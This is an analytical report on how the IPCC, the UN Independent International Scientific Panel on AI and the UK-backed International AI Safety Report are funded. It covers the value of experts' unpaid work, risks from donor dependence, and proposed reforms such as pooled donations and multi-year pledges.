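With significant cuts, the IPCC could finish the current reports on little more than it received in 2025, but it would have almost no money left to start the next cycle. Severe cuts would preserve most of the reserve, but they would also end most of the travel support that the fund exists to provide and leave many readers without the reports in their own language.

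The December session showed that meeting online might reduce African countries' participation in the IPCC. Beforehand, more than 30 African countries had written to the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections, time zones and a lack of suitable facilities. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. The secretariat normally budgets CHF 480,000 to bring delegates from poorer countries to an in-person session.

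The secretariat wrote to governments in July 2025 to ask for more money. In Bangkok it proposed that they encourage new donors, larger contributions and multi-year pledges. Skea had already asked for predictable multi-year funding in Lima, according to a draft report of that session by the IPCC (2026). Such pledges helped after 2017, when the French money arrived every year for four years.

New donors could help even if each gave little. According to the Lima list, 133 member countries had never given to the fund. If each of them gave CHF 10,000 a year, the IPCC would receive CHF 1.3 million, nearly as much as the United States gave in 2024. Some of these countries cannot afford that, and others see little reason to give because they have the same vote either way. If the United States resumed giving at its 2024 level, yearly contributions would rise to about CHF 5.2 million, still short of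 the CHF 5.8 million that the secretariat needs to finish the cycle without cuts.

Governments have so far responded by asking one another for money. In Lima, they noted the fall in contributions "with concern" and invited members to give, and to give more if possible. They discussed the fund again in Bangkok, but EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* mentions no new funding commitments.

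The 2027 budget that governments approved in December is about a quarter below the Lima forecast. Part of the difference comes from postponed meetings, and that part is a saving only if the meetings never happen or move online. If governments approve the meetings in Singapore, the secretariat will have nine months to organise them and will need to pay for them from the same reserve.

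## What experts give unpaid

The IPCC's Trust Fund buys flights for some authors but pays none of them to write. Their salaries come from universities, research institutes and other employers, so the cost of their time does not appear in the IPCC's accounts. The UN panel's 40 members also work without pay. The Report has a group of paid writers, but its advisers and reviewers, who outnumber them, probably receive nothing from the UK for their work.

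### Paid and unpaid work on the Report

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, but not all were volunteers. The table covers the groups that Bengio and colleagues list, except the secretariat.

| Group | Size | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | Ministerial appointment, no published fee |
| Writers | 33 | Mila's contract covers their pay |
| Advisers to the chair | 2 | Consultants from July 2025, so probably paid |
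| Senior advisers | 24 | No published fee |
| Nominees of governments and international organisations | 32 | No published fee |
| Outside reviewers | About 70 individuals, 30 civil society groups and 18 companies | No published fee |

The terms are clearest for the writers, whom DSIT paid through Mila, although it did not publish individual rates. Only two of the 33 writers, Stephen Clare and Girish Sastry, describe themselves as independent. The others name a university, think tank or other organisation, which may have continued to pay their salaries while they wrote. A fee matters more to independent writers, who have no employer to pay them during that time.

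Bengio's terms as chair are less clear, because DSIT may have settled any fee in a separate letter of appointment.

The senior advisers guide and support the writers. In its 2024 procedures, the UK government promises to publish their names and give them shared credit in return, but does not mention money. Seventeen of the 24 advisers work at universities, which often treat this kind of advice as a normal part of a professor's job.

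Government nominees have to comment on drafts and promote the findings in their own countries. Some are officials whose pay already covers this work, but others are not. In the UK government's first list of nominees, from February 2024, Canada's nominee was its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and Australia's was Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national research agency. Brazil's was André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, a professor at the University of São Paulo. Unless Brazil's government paid for his time, either he worked unpaid or the university paid for it.

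Reviewing is a greater burden for small organisations. A small charity has to take the week an employee spends on a draft from its other work, while Google DeepMind and Microsoft can ask an employee to do it and have a commercial reason to.

### What the UN panel's members receive

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* described membership as "a non-remunerated position" for three years. It did not say how many hours a week members should expect to work, though UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 required candidates to commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing. According to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary, *UN Secretary‑General submits 40 nominees for independent scientific AI panel* (2026), a UN official told reporters at a February 2026 briefing that members would give significant personal time.

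Members of UN expert bodies usually receive travel costs and a daily allowance but no fee. A few bodies used to pay small fees, but in 2002 the General Assembly cut these to one dollar a year.

As experts on mission, members have legal protection under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. States that have joined the convention may not arrest or detain them or seize their baggage while they are on a mission, and their papers are also protected. Nobody can sue or prosecute them for what they say, write or do as part of the mission, even after it ends. The Secretary-General can waive this immunity if it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

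This protection could matter to a panel that writes about powerful companies. In 1999, the International Court of Justice advised that a UN expert on judicial independence, Param Cumaraswamy, was immune from defamation suits that companies brought in Malaysia over a magazine interview. A member of the AI panel could expect similar protection for a passage in a panel report, but probably not for a comment made purely as a university professor.

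When experts travel on a mission, the UN normally pays for the ticket and gives them a daily subsistence allowance. The allowance is a flat sum, varying by city, for a hotel, meals and small expenses, and is not a wage. Their status as experts on mission does not guarantee that the UN has the money, and this panel relies on donors for these costs.

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI receive no allowance for most of their work, because they do it at home. The panel averaged almost five virtual meetings a week before its preliminary report. With seven working groups, few members would have needed to attend them all, but a member who joined only a quarter would still have been on a call more than once a week, besides reading, drafting and spending three days in Madrid.

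### The workload of IPCC authors

The IPCC does not pay the hundreds of experts who write its reports or the thousands who help review them. Authors from richer countries get no travel money from the Trust Fund, so they need their government or employer to pay for their trips as well as their time.

Estimates of that time are rough. Inside Climate News reported that IPCC chair Jim Skea acknowledged that uncertainty about the timetable makes the work harder for researchers who volunteer hundreds of hours. Richard Alley, a Pennsylvania State University geoscientist who used to work on IPCC reports, also spoke of hundreds of hours in the outlet's *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. Neither figure comes from timesheets, and it is unclear whether the hours are per year or per report.

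There is better evidence that the work has grown. Connors, Pirani and colleagues (2023), in *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors’ Survey Report*, analysed replies from 152 of the 234 authors and review editors who worked on the physical science of climate change. Between the fourth and sixth assessments, the published literature on climate change grew by more than 500% and the number of review comments by 260%. The average author team grew by only 140%, and it shrank between the fifth and sixth.

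Some authors stopped contributing, which left more work for their teammates. An unpaid author who falls behind has no fee to lose, and the IPCC has little to offer the colleagues who take over the work. The survey cannot show why people dropped out, because those who did probably did not answer it.

Online meetings saved travel but meant that some scientists had to meet in the middle of the night. Michael Wehner, a climate scientist in California, recalled in Gulf News' *234 scientists spent years working on United Nations report for free* that every possible meeting time was "two o'clock in the morning for somebody". The UN panel on AI has members in Chile, Japan and Australia, so its weekly calls probably have the same problem.

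### What the time is worth

A simple way to value donated time is to multiply the number of people by the hours each gives and the cost of an hour:

value = people × hours per person × cost per hour

As a low illustration for the UN panel, if each of the 40 members gave three hours a week for 48 weeks a year, and an hour cost the employer $50, their time would be worth $288,000 a year. As a high illustration, at ten hours a week and $150 an hour, which is closer to the cost of a senior researcher at a technology company, it would be worth $2.88 million. The UN has not published figures for either the hours or their cost.

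The low illustration of three hours a week almost certainly understates the members' work in the spring of 2026. It comes to 39 hours over 13 weeks, and the Madrid meeting alone would have taken about 24, leaving 15 for every call and all the reading and writing. The figure is plausible for the whole year only if the members were much less busy in the second half, when they also produced a brief on the incident at OpenAI.

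The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on nature for governments, has estimated the value of its experts' unpaid work. In *Financial and budgetary arrangements for the Platform* (2021), the secretariat assumed that experts gave 10% to 20% of their working time and that a full year of an academic's time cost $52,000. It counted 533 experts in 2019 and 498 in 2020. This made their work over the two years worth $5.4 million to $10.7 million, compared with about $11.1 million that the trust fund received in cash. For 2014 to 2020, the secretariat valued the experts' work at $29.4 million to $57.7 million, compared with $41 million in cash.

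The next table applies the same method to the UN panel. Assuming a working year of 1,700 hours, $52,000 a year is about $31 an hour.

| Method | Hours per member per year | Cost per hour | Value for 40 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low illustration | 144 | $50 | $288,000 |
| High illustration | 480 | $150 | $2.88 million |
| IPBES, 10% of working time | 170 | $31 | $208,000 |
| IPBES, 20% of working time | 340 | $31 | $416,000 |

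The hours are similar, so most of the difference comes from the hourly rate. The IPBES salary, from a 2012 book, is an average for academics in 28 countries, adjusted for local prices. It leaves out pensions, offices and a decade of pay rises. AI researchers also usually earn more than the average academic. At $100 an hour, the same 10% to 20% of working time would be worth between $680,000 and $1.36 million.

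A reasonable guess is therefore that the UN panel members' unpaid work is worth about $1 million a year. That is more than the $400,000 to $800,000 that one in-person meeting and three drafters might cost, so the members' employers may well be contributing more than the four donors the secretariat thanked. If members do the work in the evenings and at weekends, they are giving their own time rather than their employers'.

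These figures measure what the time costs, not how useful it is. An hour of a famous professor's time costs a lot even if the professor contributes little to the call. The estimate also leaves out unpaid helpers such as students and assistants. IPBES, for example, had seven volunteer interns in 2019 and 2020, who each worked full time for three to six months.

### Does unpaid work protect independence?

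An unpaid expert has no fee to lose by writing something that the UN or a donor dislikes. This is an advantage, especially for a body funded by a few voluntary donors. Experts can also keep volunteering after a political change stops their government's funding. Inside Climate News reported in 2026 that about 50 Americans were among the IPCC authors and reviewers who were still meeting as scheduled, although the US government had stopped contributing to the Trust Fund.

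UN panel members still need their salaries, and an employer that pays for an expert's time may influence that expert more than a modest UN fee would. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel has not published members' declarations of interests. Without them, readers can't see which employers give members paid time for the work.

The European Union pays the experts on the scientific panel that helps it enforce its AI Act and reimburses their travel and subsistence, according to *European Commission Seeks Experts for New AI Scientific Panel*, an announcement by CEPIS, a federation of computing societies. In its call for candidates, the European Commission (2025) required them to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models when they applied and throughout their term. The UN panel doesn't pay its members and requires them only to disclose ties to such providers.

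Paying experts makes a strict rule on outside work easier to justify, because it partly compensates them for work they may have to turn down. But the UN could probably have filled all 40 seats on its panel without company employees even without offering pay, since more than two thirds of the members hold university posts. Pay also doesn't have to limit experts' freedom, if the International AI Safety Report is right that its writers had full discretion over a text the UK paid for.

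### Who can afford to take part

About 65 people applied for each seat on the UN panel, even though the position is unpaid. That figure leaves out anyone who did not apply because they could not afford to serve.

Large technology companies can easily spare a senior employee for a few hours a week. The United Nations lists panel members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, as well as a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI. None of the Report's 33 writers names a developer of leading AI models as an employer. This difference is only weak evidence that unpaid seats favour companies, because the UN sought members from the private sector and Bengio may have avoided choosing writers from it.

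The panel is more diverse by nationality than by employer, and its eight African members show more clearly how much an employer matters. Four are professors at universities in Canada, Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States. One leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and another runs a company, CoastGIS. Only two, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda, have their main posts at African universities.

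Unpaid work is only one possible reason for this. Many African researchers moved abroad for better-funded laboratories long before the UN created the panel, and the publications they produced there may have helped them win a seat. Some keep close ties to their home countries. Tegawendé Bissyandé, the professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* reports that fewer than 20% of authors on the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, came from institutions in the global south, compared with more than 40% in the sixth cycle. The share of women rose from under 10% to over 30%. So a body can recruit many more people from poorer countries without paying them, at least if it pays for their travel. But researchers from the global south are still underrepresented, since most of the world's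 people live there.

Experts selected as authors may also lack the time to do the work. In the survey by Connors and colleagues, people from Africa made up 9% of those the IPCC had selected but only 3% of those who replied. About 5 of the 21 people from Africa replied, compared with 65% of the whole group. Some of the others may have dropped out, had too much other work, or simply ignored an 80-question survey. Climate Words' *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, an online explainer, lists the intense, unpaid workload among the barriers that experts report, along with language, discrimination and a lack of funding.

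Travel support removes only one of these barriers. It covers a flight to Madrid, but not a replacement teacher for a lecturer with a heavy teaching load. The International Law Commission, one of the bodies whose fees the General Assembly cut in 2002, has complained that the loss especially affects its rapporteurs from developing countries, who had used the money to support their research.

Moving meetings online does not solve the problem either. Connors and colleagues found that authors from developing countries were significantly less likely than those from developed countries to see anything positive in virtual work. The UN panel did most of its early work online, which saved its donors money but may have made it harder for some members to take part.

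A predictable timetable would help experts arrange cover at work. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner, a lead author of an upcoming IPCC report, told Inside Climate News that uncertainty about deadlines can exclude researchers, especially those from the global south. Members of the UN panel can plan for its next annual report, which is due in May 2027, but not for thematic briefs on unforeseen events.

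## The three arrangements compared, and the changes proposed

The table below compares how the three bodies get their money. It converts published figures to US dollars at rounded market rates for the end of December 2025: $1.35 to the pound and $1.26 to the Swiss franc.

| | The Report | The UN panel | The IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to spend | A UK government department | General Assembly resolution 79/325 and agreements with donors | A budget that member governments adopt by consensus |
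| Known yearly cash | $972,000 (Mila contract, ten months of 2025/26) | Not published | $4.8 million received and $8.7 million spent in 2025 |
| Who pays the secretariat | The UK, probably including Mila's staff | UN bodies and possibly donors | The Trust Fund, except for two senior posts that WMO and UNEP pay for |
| Number of payers | 1 | 4 named donors, plus the UN bodies that lend staff | 29 in 2024 |
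| Largest payer's share | 100% of the known cash | Not published | 27% in 2024 (United States) |
| Length of commitment | Ten months for the last known contract | Not published | Mostly a year at a time, with some longer pledges |
| Private money | No published rule | Allowed, including from companies | Foundations have given small sums, but no company has |
| Amounts published | Contracts, but not staff costs | No | Yes for cash, but rarely for in-kind help |

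Inside Climate News puts the IPCC's annual operating budget at about $9 million, which comes from voluntary government contributions. The Trust Fund spent close to that amount in 2025 but received a little over half of it.

### Why the totals are hard to compare

The cash figures cover different things. The Mila contract mainly pays people to write and edit, while the IPCC pays no authors and spends much of its money on travel. The contract figure excludes the cost of the UK's own officials, and the Trust Fund figure excludes most of the cost of the technical support units. The exchange rate affects the comparison much less, since a pound worth five cents more would add only $36,000 to the value of the Mila contract.

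Rough estimates can fill some of the gaps. The UK probably spent between $1.2 million and $2.2 million on the second edition of the Report, including the cost of its officials. The four richer hosts of IPCC support units may add about $5 million a year to the $8.7 million that the Trust Fund spent. One in-person meeting and three full-time drafters for the UN panel might cost $400,000 to $800,000 a year, but this estimate excludes the 18 other people who supported the preliminary report.

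Even so, the IPCC clearly costs more than either AI body. Its Trust Fund alone spent about four times the upper estimate for the Report. Even if all 18 of the UN panel's other helpers had worked for it full time at $200,000 a year each, the panel would have cost about half what the fund spent.

It is not clear which of the two AI bodies costs more. If the 18 helpers gave half their time and a full-time post cost $150,000, they would add $1.35 million to the panel's cost, making it about the same as the Report's. If most of them only joined a weekly call, the panel would cost less than the Report.

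The comparisons of payer numbers and disclosure are sound because they do not depend on the totals. But a count of payers can make a body look less dependent on a single donor than it is. One of the UN panel's four donors could be giving nine tenths of the money without outsiders knowing.

### If the largest payer stopped

The IPCC has lost its largest contributor twice. The United States supplied 45% of all contributions in 2016 and nothing in 2017, yet the total rose slightly, from CHF 4.4 million to CHF 4.6 million. According to the donor list that the IPCC published in 2025, the UK, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland together gave about CHF 1.4 million more in 2017 than in 2016. The UK's figure for 2017 includes about CHF 304,000 that the country paid over the next two years.

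Other donors did not make up for the second loss, in 2025. The IPCC used its reserve to cover the difference between income and spending, and would otherwise have had to cut its spending by 45%. Even if the United States had repeated its 2024 payment, the fund would have spent about CHF 1.7 million more than it received.

The IPCC could absorb the loss of US funding because it had 28 other contributors and a reserve worth about ten times the yearly US contribution. The Report has only one funder and no known reserve.

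If the UK withdrew from the Report just after publishing an edition, Mila would have no new contract, the writers would go back to their other work, and the AI Security Institute would reassign its nine officials. Bengio would need someone else to appoint him or have to continue without a government's backing.

Another funder could replace the Mila contract fairly easily. The sum is modest for a foundation or a rich government, and in 2025 DSIT needed only about six weeks from its public notice to the start of the contract. The officials would be harder to replace. In August 2024, when the UN was still discussing whether to create a panel, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) described the institute's knowledgeable secretariat as a significant boon to the Report and said the UN would find it difficult to replicate. A new host would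 also have to persuade about 30 governments to nominate reviewers again.

Time would also be short. Planning for the 2026 edition began a year before it came out, so a host that took several months to get organised would probably publish late or produce a less substantial report. The Report could survive one missed year, but after two, many of the people who know how to produce it would have moved on.

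Outsiders cannot tell who the UN panel's largest donor is, but Spain, which offered to host the Madrid meeting, can serve as an example. If Spain stopped giving, the panel might have to find $100,000 to $200,000 for the next such meeting. Germany or Japan could host it, or the members could meet online, as they did more than 60 times in three months. The annual report would probably still come out on time, although the members might find it harder to settle disagreements.

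The loss would be more serious if the departing donor paid the three drafters, who might cost $300,000 to $600,000 a year. The panel has not disclosed whether any donor pays them. ODET may be the panel's most important supporter, though it is not on the donor list, since nine of the 21 people who helped with the preliminary report work there. If a cash shortage forced the UN to move those nine to other work, a donor could offer money but could not quickly supply people who know the UN's procedures.

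### What the early proposals said about money

As early as October 2023, the *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, by Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, called for a "stable funding base that allows for complete analytic independence". Its co-authors included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The proposal left how to obtain long-term funding for further discussion.

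Pouget and colleagues recommended two separate bodies after a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, held with researchers at Oxford. The UN would run a broad assessment over a cycle of several years, with governments deeply involved. Independent scientists would publish a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. The report would have a permanent home and a long-term commitment of resources.

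The Oxford researchers' later plan for the UN panel was more detailed but gave no budget figure. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a committee of 15 to 20 experts and four working groups of another 15 to 20 experts each. A council of 40 member states would approve the budget "if applicable". Each working group would have a vice-chair from an organisation with relevant knowledge and resources, such as ITU or UNESCO. The plan therefore relied on other institutions to support much of the work, as the UN panel now does.

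This panel would have had 75 to 100 experts, about twice as many as the one the General Assembly created. Bringing them all together once would have cost about $190,000 to $500,000, at $2,500 to $5,000 per person, not counting the council's three meetings a year.

### Pooling the UN panel's donations

Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to receive pooled or ring-fenced contributions instead of earmarked national donations. In a pool, the donors' money goes into one account and no donor can link its share to a particular chapter or meeting. Ring-fencing reserves money for the panel, so ODET could not spend it on other projects. If Arvenia's $100,000 went into a pool, the panel could still write a chapter on AI in farming, but only if its members thought the subject deserved one.

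They also want the panel to publish the amounts and conditions of all donations. They propose a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, because ODET has its own policy mandate.

Donors may give less to a pool because they like to show voters or trustees what their money bought. For example, Spain can point to a meeting in Madrid, which is easier to explain than a share of a UN account. The IPCC's experience is weak evidence of this risk. Contributions to its Trust Fund, which mostly pools donors' money, have fallen, while five governments have made earmarked contributions for the support unit in Malaysia. But the fund lost money for other reasons too, including American politics.

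Pooling also does little to reduce reliance on a dominant donor, as the IPCC's past dependence on the United States shows. Tucker and colleagues do not propose a limit on any donor's share. Such a limit would help, but it would be hard to apply to a panel with only four donors, which may need to accept whatever money it is offered.

Publishing the amounts is the easiest of these changes. The secretariat could do it without a new resolution or new money, and the IPCC publishes donations as small as CHF 50. Paragraph 11 of resolution 79/325 already requires contributions to be public, even though some donors may prefer privacy.

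### A place in the UN's regular budget

The General Assembly could instead pay for the panel from the regular budget. At $1 million a year, the panel would use about 0.03% of the 2026 budget. It would not need to ask AI companies or foundations for money, and its staff could spend less time on fundraising. Alternatively, the Assembly could pay only for a few permanent posts and leave donors to cover travel. The IPCC's parent bodies similarly pay the two most senior people in its secretariat.

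The main difficulty is that the panel would then depend on member states agreeing to fund it and paying on time. The United States could oppose its budget line every year, and the UN's recent cash shortages show that the panel might not receive the money even if the line were approved.

Governments that pay through a common budget may also expect more control. Under the plan by Morse and colleagues, the council of 40 states would have approved both the budget and the annual report, and could have changed the report's wording by a two-thirds vote. They argued that this involvement would make governments more likely to use the findings. But scientists who needed the council to approve next year's budget might have avoided disputing its changes to the report.

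The negotiators chose a panel with much less government involvement. Tony Oweke recalls in a Council on Foreign Relations article that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance, while the Global North fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Regular funding need not bring back the council, because the Assembly could fund a few posts without gaining any right to approve the findings. It would be wise to state in writing, before the first budget debate, that funding gives the Assembly no such right.

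### Longer commitments

Multi-year pledges would let both AI bodies plan beyond the next edition. Donors to the UN panel could promise yearly payments until the members' terms end in February 2029. The UK could commission two or three editions of the Report at once and appoint the chair for the same period. The longer appointment would also make the chair less vulnerable to a minister who disliked an edition, since the next decision on it would be further away.

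The IPCC's records show both the value of such pledges and their main weakness, which is that they end. France's 2018 pledge brought in about CHF 1.2 million a year until 2022. French contributions then fell to about CHF 571,000 in 2023 and CHF 611,000 in 2024. Denmark promised CHF 1.5 million in 2018 and finished paying in 2022. The IPCC recorded no new Danish contribution between then and June 2025.

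A pledge is therefore most useful if the body starts looking for the next one well before the current one runs out. A new government may also break a pledge, particularly if parliament has to approve the money each year. In the UK, a longer commitment would also limit competition. DSIT chose Mila without a competition because of Bengio's role as chair, and a three-year contract on the same grounds would exclude other suppliers for longer.

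### More than one host for the Report

Several governments could share the cost of the Report. If the UK and three others split the estimated $1.2 million to $2.2 million equally, each would pay $300,000 to $550,000. If one withdrew, the Report would lose a quarter of its funding instead of all of it, and the other three could probably cover that share for a year while they looked for a replacement.

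Pouget and colleagues suggested, as one option, that a secretariat for the international network of AI safety institutes could collect money from the network's members and take over the UK's role. They rated the network as strong at withstanding political disputes but weak on global inclusiveness, in both cases because its members were few and on friendly terms. They also warned that some institutes might lack the money to contribute, or might have to take it from their other work.

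Their paper considered two other hosts. The OECD has long experience of producing yearly technical reports. But it usually needs agreement among its 38 members, which could be difficult now that one of them, the United States, has left the Report's advisory panel. The International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation that brings together scientific bodies, has fewer political ties. But it often gets its money project by project, so it might be able to host the Report without giving it much financial security.

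Shared funding could also slow the Report down. The UK can now settle the budget within one department and leave the content to the chair. Four hosts might disagree about who should be chair, which risks to cover and whose officials should run the secretariat. The IPCC's dispute over its 2027 budget shows how serious such disagreements can become. IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures, IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline* noted that contentious meetings could also raise the IPCC's costs if they run late or need extra days.

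A small group could avoid much of this by agreeing on the rules first. The hosts could set the total budget by majority vote and keep the present rule that the chair has the final say over scope and content. They would still have to agree on a chair, and a government that pays a quarter of the cost may want influence over that choice more than any other.

### Sharing work or merging

The Report and the UN panel review much of the same research, so they could save money by working together. Pouget and colleagues suggested sharing advisers, experts or staff, holding joint events, and signing an agreement under which the UN would formally request the yearly report on advanced AI. Some sharing already happens informally, since Bengio leads both efforts and the panel cites the Report. The two secretariats could also keep a common database of studies or split the cost of translation.

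Morse and colleagues proposed a closer link, with the UK's institute as vice-chair of the UN panel's working group on capabilities and risks, on behalf of the wider network of institutes. They wrote that this would make it easier to integrate the two reports "if so desired". The institute would also have brought staff and experience at no cost to the UN.

A full merger would save more, but it would remove the protection of having two bodies with different funders. At present, the UN panel would keep running if the UK withdrew, and the Report would keep running through a UN cash crisis, but after a merger one funding dispute could stop both. The United States, which objects to the UN panel, might also object to the joint work. Robert Trager, who co-wrote the Oxford plan, also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which argued for separate bodies and warned that too much entanglement could slow or compromise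 the independent report.

The case for separation has weakened in one respect. Pouget and colleagues recommended that the UN produce a slow, broad assessment with heavy government involvement, but the General Assembly created a panel of independent scientists that reports every year. The two bodies therefore overlap more than they would have under that plan. They still differ in that the UN panel has a broader scope and the Report has a larger team of paid writers.

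Pouget and colleagues thought that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable. They wrote this before the United States voted against the panel's members and the UN cut 2,900 positions. The UN still has the wider membership, but the Report has more reliable funding, at least for as long as the UK wants to keep providing it.
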